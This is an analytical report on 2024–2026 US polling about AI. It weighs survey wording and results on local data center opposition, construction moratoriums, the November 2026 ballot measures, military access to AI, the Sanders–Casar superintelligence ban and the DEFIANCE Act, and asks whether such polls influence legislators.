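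### Opposition to local data centers

AI data centers are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and they use a great deal of electricity. The March poll with Groundwork reached 1,149 people, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows Most in US Know Corporate Greed Is to Blame*. Groundwork Collaborative's *Americans Call for Corporate Profiteering Crackdown* has the main results:

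- 57 percent opposed new AI data centers in their community.
- 65 percent expected new data centers to raise their energy bills.
- 76 percent thought technology companies should pay all or most of the cost of the grid upgrades their data centers require.

Unfavorable views of AI data centers exceeded favorable ones by 16 points, compared with 8 points for AI companies. Only cryptocurrency companies had a wider gap, at 28 points. Energy prices were rising at the time because of the war with Iran, and two thirds of respondents reported higher electricity bills than a year earlier.

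Groundwork has a position on all of this, and at least one question in the poll argued for it. Respondents who favored public leadership on energy were agreeing that the public sector "doesn't collect profits and can pass on savings to customers". The opposition to local data centers does not seem to be a product of the sponsor's wording, though, because pollsters with no connection to Groundwork find similar numbers:

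| Poll, all 2026 | Oppose a data center nearby (%) |
|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 49 |
| Data for Progress and Groundwork, March | 57 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61 |
| Milltown Partners, published July | 34 |
| NBC and CBS exit polls, November | 76 |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | 57 |

The two Annenberg surveys are the best evidence that opposition to local data centers grew during the year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* also reports that views of AI in general stayed stable over the same months.

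The exit polls and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* differ by 19 points, even though both covered voters in November. The exit polls may have pushed the figure up by offering a choice between support and opposition with no easy way to be undecided. The outlier is a survey by Milltown, a communications consultancy, in which 38 percent would support a data center near their home, according to Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026). Another 28 percent took neither side.

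### How many voters want a moratorium?

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt to construction and is separate from the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. New Orleans passed a one-year ban in 2026, and New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium.

In summer 2026, Data for Progress found that 63 percent of voters, including 58 percent of Republicans, backed a pause of at least a year. This figure has circulated through a summary of a New York Times opinion piece, without the question's wording or the sample size, so it deserves less weight than the March results. It is in line with some polls and far above others:

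| Poll, all 2026 | Choice | For a halt or limits (%) | Other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHM, Oregon, August | Temporarily block construction | 66 | |
| Data for Progress, summer | Pause for at least a year | 63 | |
| Milltown, July | Temporary construction ban | Nearly half | 16 against |
| Morning Consult for ARI, July | Limit construction, stronger rules, or support construction | 29 | 42 stronger rules, 14 support construction, 15 not sure |
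| Morning Consult for ARI, July | Moratorium or clear rules | 23 | 57 clear rules |

In the Oregon poll, the closest match, 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans supported a temporary block, according to OPB (2026). DHM asked respondents about ten AI policies, five that would restrict the industry and five that would help it, so the list was balanced overall.

Support for limiting data center construction drops by more than half when a question offers regulation as an alternative. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a survey of 2,202 registered voters, the most popular statement was that data centers bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. The statement for limiting construction also required respondents to agree that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, which many people who would accept a pause may not believe.

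Both kinds of result can be accurate. If 63 percent would back a pause but only 23 percent prefer one to clear rules, then at least 40 of the 63 points come from people who did not choose a pause when offered clear rules instead. Similarly, in Milltown's survey, nearly half wanted a temporary ban and 34 percent opposed a data center near home, so a good number of the ban's supporters did not object to a data center nearby. Axios suggests that a moratorium appeals to such people as a way to force answers about costs and water. A later poll, reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), found that support for statewide moratoriums softened if companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage.

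The 63 percent is best read as the share willing to accept a pause. Some of them might still accept construction if the companies offered the right terms.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers. These are the nearest thing to an official count for any AI question that Data for Progress has asked. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of 47, according to Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, which draws on a tracker that Lundry built for the election. It took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. (Before the election, Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) counted at least 44 municipalities. The totals are compatible, since Wilmington, Ohio, alone voted on four measures.)

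Lundry sorted the measures by type:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81 |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Moratorium or pause, all in Maine | 7 | 74 |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71 |
| Process rule that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51 |
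| Conditions on a data center seeking a tax break | 1 | 87 |

The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centers. Lundry thinks people vote against a data center they can picture and care less about a procedure. This may be right, but different towns voted on different texts, so the effects of wording and place cannot be separated in the table. Stockton University made a better-controlled comparison by asking the same New Jersey voters about three locations. They split 40–40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town.

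The ballot results confirm the direction of the Data for Progress polls but not the size of the majorities, because measures reach the ballot where a project has already angered people or a council has taken up the issue. Maine's seven moratoriums averaged 74 percent support, 11 points above the national poll on a pause, but seven towns in one state are not a representative sample of the country. The full set of measures is also geographically concentrated, with 21 of the 47 in Ohio.

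The evidence is less clear on how much the issue affected votes for candidates. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers had a major or crucial influence on how they voted for Congress. In an OpenAI-funded TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters in late October, 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue.

TrueDot also split its sample at random. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had any influence, and only 33 percent reported any. With about 976 people in each group, chance would account for around 4 points of the 24-point gap. OpenAI had an interest in the lower number, but random assignment makes the effect of the wording hard to dispute. Data for Progress's own results for swing voters fit the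 lower estimate better, since 38 percent named the economy, jobs and the cost of living as the issue that mattered most in choosing a candidate.

### Military access and catastrophic risk

Data for Progress came closest to polling on the dangers of advanced AI in its March 2026 poll for Demand Progress. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted access to its technology. The Trump administration declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued on March 9, the day after the poll closed, according to Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

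The questions did not name Anthropic. Respondents read that the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) says it needs unrestricted access to keep an advantage over China and Russia. They also read that some companies object to weapons that can select and kill targets without human approval. They then agreed or disagreed with giving the government the power to force companies to hand over such access for military operations. A second question used the same form for the analysis of citizens' personal data, and mentioned location tracking, web browsing and phone records. Data for Progress (2026) published these results from 1,251 likely voters:

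| Government should be able to compel access for | All, agree–disagree | Democrats | Independents and third party | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military operations | 39–53 | 27–67 | 27–62 | 55–36 |
| Analyzing citizens' personal data | 29–66 | 23–74 | 17–76 | 40–52 |

These questions are fairer than many in the group's earlier AI polls, because each includes the government's reason as well as the companies'. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would have favored the government here. The split between the parties on military use is the widest in any of these AI polls. It probably reflects views of the administration more than views of weapons. In a February poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, 81 percent of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force,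 according to Public Citizen. A Republican can hold that view and still think the Pentagon, not a company, should decide how to use the technology.

Data for Progress appears to have published nothing in 2025 or 2026 on safety testing, catastrophic risk or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), though other groups did. In the Bullfinch poll for Demand Progress, 79 percent of registered voters thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 10 percent disagreed. Two thirds believed AI could be used in dangerous ways within a few years, according to Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). The question gave examples of these dangers, including biological and nuclear weapons, and respondents only had to agree that such uses were possible. In the Oregon poll, 89 percent wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful models, 23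 points more than the share who wanted a temporary block on data centers.

In an October 2026 survey, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported the same month that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

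## How advocates and legislators used the polls

Advocacy groups and sympathetic news sites account for most of the documented uses of Data for Progress's AI polls. No member of Congress is known to have cited them in a press release, op-ed or bill announcement, though hearing records may contain some citations. Legislators do quote other pollsters' AI polls.

### Campaigns and memos

Accountable Tech put the June 2024 crosstabs on its website while it was opposing the Senate's plan to fund AI research. The Data for Progress file includes the full wording of its four questions. Accountable Tech's written summary overstates the forced-choice result. The group does not appear to have based a public campaign on the results.

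In March 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary pledge at the White House that their data centers would not raise households' electricity bills. Two weeks later, Groundwork Collaborative released its poll with Data for Progress and announced that Americans "reject" the administration's reliance on such promises.

The release reports no results from a question about the pledge. Groundwork's main evidence is that 60 percent wanted the public sector to modernize the electricity grid and 58 percent wanted it to run the utilities. Both questions gave respondents a reason to choose the public sector, and Groundwork left those reasons out. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the reasons, including a description of the grid as something that should "not generate profits for shareholders".

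A voter can prefer public utilities and still welcome a promise from technology companies to cover their own costs. The 76 percent who wanted those companies to pay all or most of the cost of grid upgrades were asking for roughly what the pledge promised. They may well have doubted that the companies would keep the pledge, but Groundwork has no figure on that.

Groundwork and Common Dreams also report one result differently. Both say about six in ten respondents thought a crackdown on price gouging would lower electricity costs most effectively, but Groundwork reports that 26 percent chose increasing supply, while Common Dreams reports 35 percent. Groundwork's claim that more than twice as many chose the crackdown is true only with the 26 percent figure.

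In its April 2026 memo, Public Citizen warned lawmakers that those aligned with the industry are "on the wrong side of public opinion". An earlier web version, *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, attacked the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill. Both versions cite Data for Progress on labels for election content, and the April memo also cites the pollster's finding that pessimism about the economy is growing. For polling on preemption, Public Citizen relies on YouGov and Echelon Insights.

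Public Citizen accurately reports that 85 percent of Democrats, 84 percent of independents and 81 percent of Republicans wanted labels, in almost the same words as the original post by Fairclough and Blank. Its memo omits the definition of deepfakes that respondents read earlier in the survey, but this probably matters little with majorities this large.

The weak part of the memo is Public Citizen's own summary, which claims that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Neither Data for Progress result measures this, and in a Future of Life Institute poll that the memo also lists, only 17 percent thought expert-level AI should never be developed. Public Citizen also refers to "dozens of polls conducted over the past decade", but the memo lists about two dozen, the oldest from December 2021.

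In summer 2026, a New York Times opinion piece used the 63 percent support for a data center pause as advice to Democrats.

### The superintelligence bill

Data for Progress had largely avoided the subject of superintelligence until September 2026, when it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. Sixty-eight percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.

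Common Dreams presents the result alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Coxon resigned a day before the results came out, so most of the interviews probably took place earlier.

The article does not quote the question, so it is unclear how Data for Progress described superintelligence or whether it named Sanders. The description could matter a good deal. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition may cover systems much closer to today's than many voters would picture.

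Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between required safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems. Standards won, 66 percent to 21 percent. When the only choices were a temporary ban and no regulation, the ban won, 63 percent to 17 percent. The Sanders–Casar bill contains both a ban and a route to safety rules, so some of its supporters may have mainly wanted the rules.

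### The polls that legislators quote

Sanders, who often cites polls, used a Quinnipiac survey in his Wall Street Journal op-ed *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. In the survey, 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good, and 74 percent thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. Quinnipiac is probably the safer choice for a progressive senator, since opponents can't dismiss a university's poll as the work of political allies.

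Sanders used another poll less precisely. In August 2026, he claimed that 75 percent of Americans now agreed with his call to pause data center construction. According to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says He Was Labeled 'Radical,' 'Crazy' and an Extremist* (2026), the figure came from a Heatmap Pro poll that asked about a new data center near where the respondent lived.

The Milltown survey showed that opposing a nearby data center and supporting a national pause are different opinions. Data for Progress's finding of 63 percent support for a pause would have matched Sanders's claim more closely, though the number is less impressive.

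### Bills that came before the polls

Data for Progress often asks about a proposal that a politician has already made:

| Proposal | Announced | Data for Progress poll |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI agency | January 2023 | March 2023 |
| DEFIANCE Act, Senate version | Shortly before the poll | January 31–February 1, 2024 |
| $32 billion for AI research | May 15, 2024 | June 26–27, 2024 |
| Ban on superintelligence | September 3, 2026 | Results published September 9, 2026 |

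The last announcement date comes from *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. In each case, the politicians had influenced the poll before its results could affect what they did. A favorable result may still help a bill's sponsors recruit colleagues, and Data for Progress plainly hopes its polls will have this kind of effect. Kacholia ended the 2023 post by urging policymakers to take voters' concerns into account.

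### What became of the AI agency

Representative Ted Lieu, who proposed the agency, was one of the first members of Congress to take up AI after ChatGPT's release. In early 2023, he also introduced a ChatGPT-written resolution calling for safe and ethical AI (Spectrum News, *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI*, 2023).

Congress has not created the agency, and Lieu's original proposal does not seem to have advanced. The Sanders–Casar bill also calls for a new federal regulator, but it would pause advanced AI development until that regulator is running. This goes much further than the proposal that 62 percent of voters supported in March 2023, which was for an agency without a pause.

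Voters still support the agency by itself. In a large July 2026 survey of political battlegrounds, they overwhelmingly favored a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test for AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. The article predicts growing pressure on lawmakers to back such legislation. Data for Progress had found majority support for an agency three years earlier, so any pressure from polls builds slowly.

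### The DEFIANCE Act stalls in the House

The DEFIANCE Act has gone further. The Senate passed it unanimously in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on March 7, 2024 (her office's *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act*, 2024). Five weeks earlier, Data for Progress had found at least 85 percent support in each party group.

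Ocasio-Cortez reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act in May 2025, days after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, according to The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez reintroduces bill to empower AI deepfake victims*. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours. The DEFIANCE Act would add a right for victims to sue.

The Senate passed the bill again on January 13, 2026. The House had not voted on it by early December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of where members of Congress stand. The Senate text sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 in cases tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and gives victims ten years to sue.

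The Senate text also lets victims sue more people than Data for Progress's 2024 post describes. The post mentions suing the person who created the image, but a victim could also sue people who knowingly shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Many voters would presumably accept the broader version, but the 85 percent figure is not direct evidence of that.

Public opposition does not explain the delay. House Speaker Mike Johnson told The Independent, "I'm certainly in favor of it." *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026) reports that Ocasio-Cortez blames the delay on her name being on the bill. She has an obvious interest in that explanation, but *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It* (Wheeler), published in the conservative Daily Wire, gives a similar account. Republicans reportedly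 worry that a legislative victory would help her run for president.

The celebrity and campaigner Paris Hilton appeared at the Capitol with Ocasio-Cortez in January and returned in November to press for a vote. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before this Congress ends.

### Do the polls change votes?

The case for publishing issue polls is that legislators often misjudge what voters want or fear a backlash that would never come. A poll showing support in both parties makes a yes vote look safer. Advocates can also use the poll as a threat against anyone who votes no, as Public Citizen did.

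The record on preemption can support either side of this argument. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the state-law moratorium two months after Echelon found that most voters opposed it. But in December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, despite more polls showing support for regulation. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the administration sided with industry lobbyists.

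Nobody appears to have tested whether the Data for Progress AI polls changed votes, which would require comparing legislators who saw them with similar legislators who did not. One reason to expect small effects is that a national sample of 1,225 includes an average of about three people from each of the 435 House districts. A representative can learn from it what Republicans or Democrats think nationally, but almost nothing about voters in their own district.

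### How much do voters care?

Another reason for doubt is that voters can agree with a proposal and never think about it again. Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025), which also circulates as *What the public really thinks about AI*, makes this argument against Democratic strategists who wanted their party to be "anti-AI" without reservations. It accepts that voters are anxious about AI and want more regulation, but disputes that they hate AI or rank it highly as a political issue.

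Much of its evidence comes from Democratic or left-leaning pollsters, who had little reason to make AI look popular. Blue Rose Research found 40 percent optimistic about AI and 36 percent pessimistic. Navigator found 49 percent favorable and 41 percent unfavorable. Gallup found 56 percent in favor of more government spending on AI research, well above the 34 percent who supported the $32 billion plan in Data for Progress's 2024 poll.

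In an AP-NORC poll, respondents named up to five problems for the government to work on in 2026, and 3 percent mentioned anything to do with technology, AI or social media. In Navigator's survey, 7 percent put AI among their top five issues. Yet *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) describes strong support for more AI regulation in the same survey, at similar levels in both parties. A legislator could conclude from these results that regulation is popular but can safely be ignored.

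The strategists reply that politicians help decide what voters care about. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, calls Democrats "overly cautious" in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) and warns that Vice President JD Vance could back a data center moratorium first. Mangla, of the progressive group Working Families Power, told The New Republic that both parties were missing a "political layup". Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (September 2026) gives the strategists some support, since it found that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue.

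Events since December 2025 have weakened half of the Vox argument. The essay cited a Morning Consult poll in which voters supported a ban on nearby data centers by only 41 percent to 37. By August 2026, Fox News had found 70 percent opposed to a data center in their community. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium, and Axios attributes midterm candidates' wider move toward a pause to the change in opinion.

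Polls in 2026 suggest that AI was a low priority for most voters. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey, 84 percent of voters named democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their top issue, leaving 16 percent for all other issues, including AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue.

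Top-issue questions probably understate concern about AI, because a voter worried about layoffs or electricity bills may answer "the economy". The Vox essay also acknowledges that mass unemployment or a financial crash could make the backlash much stronger. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* bases its case for campaigning against AI partly on those two possibilities. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether Democrats should oppose AI before such a shock or wait to see if one comes.
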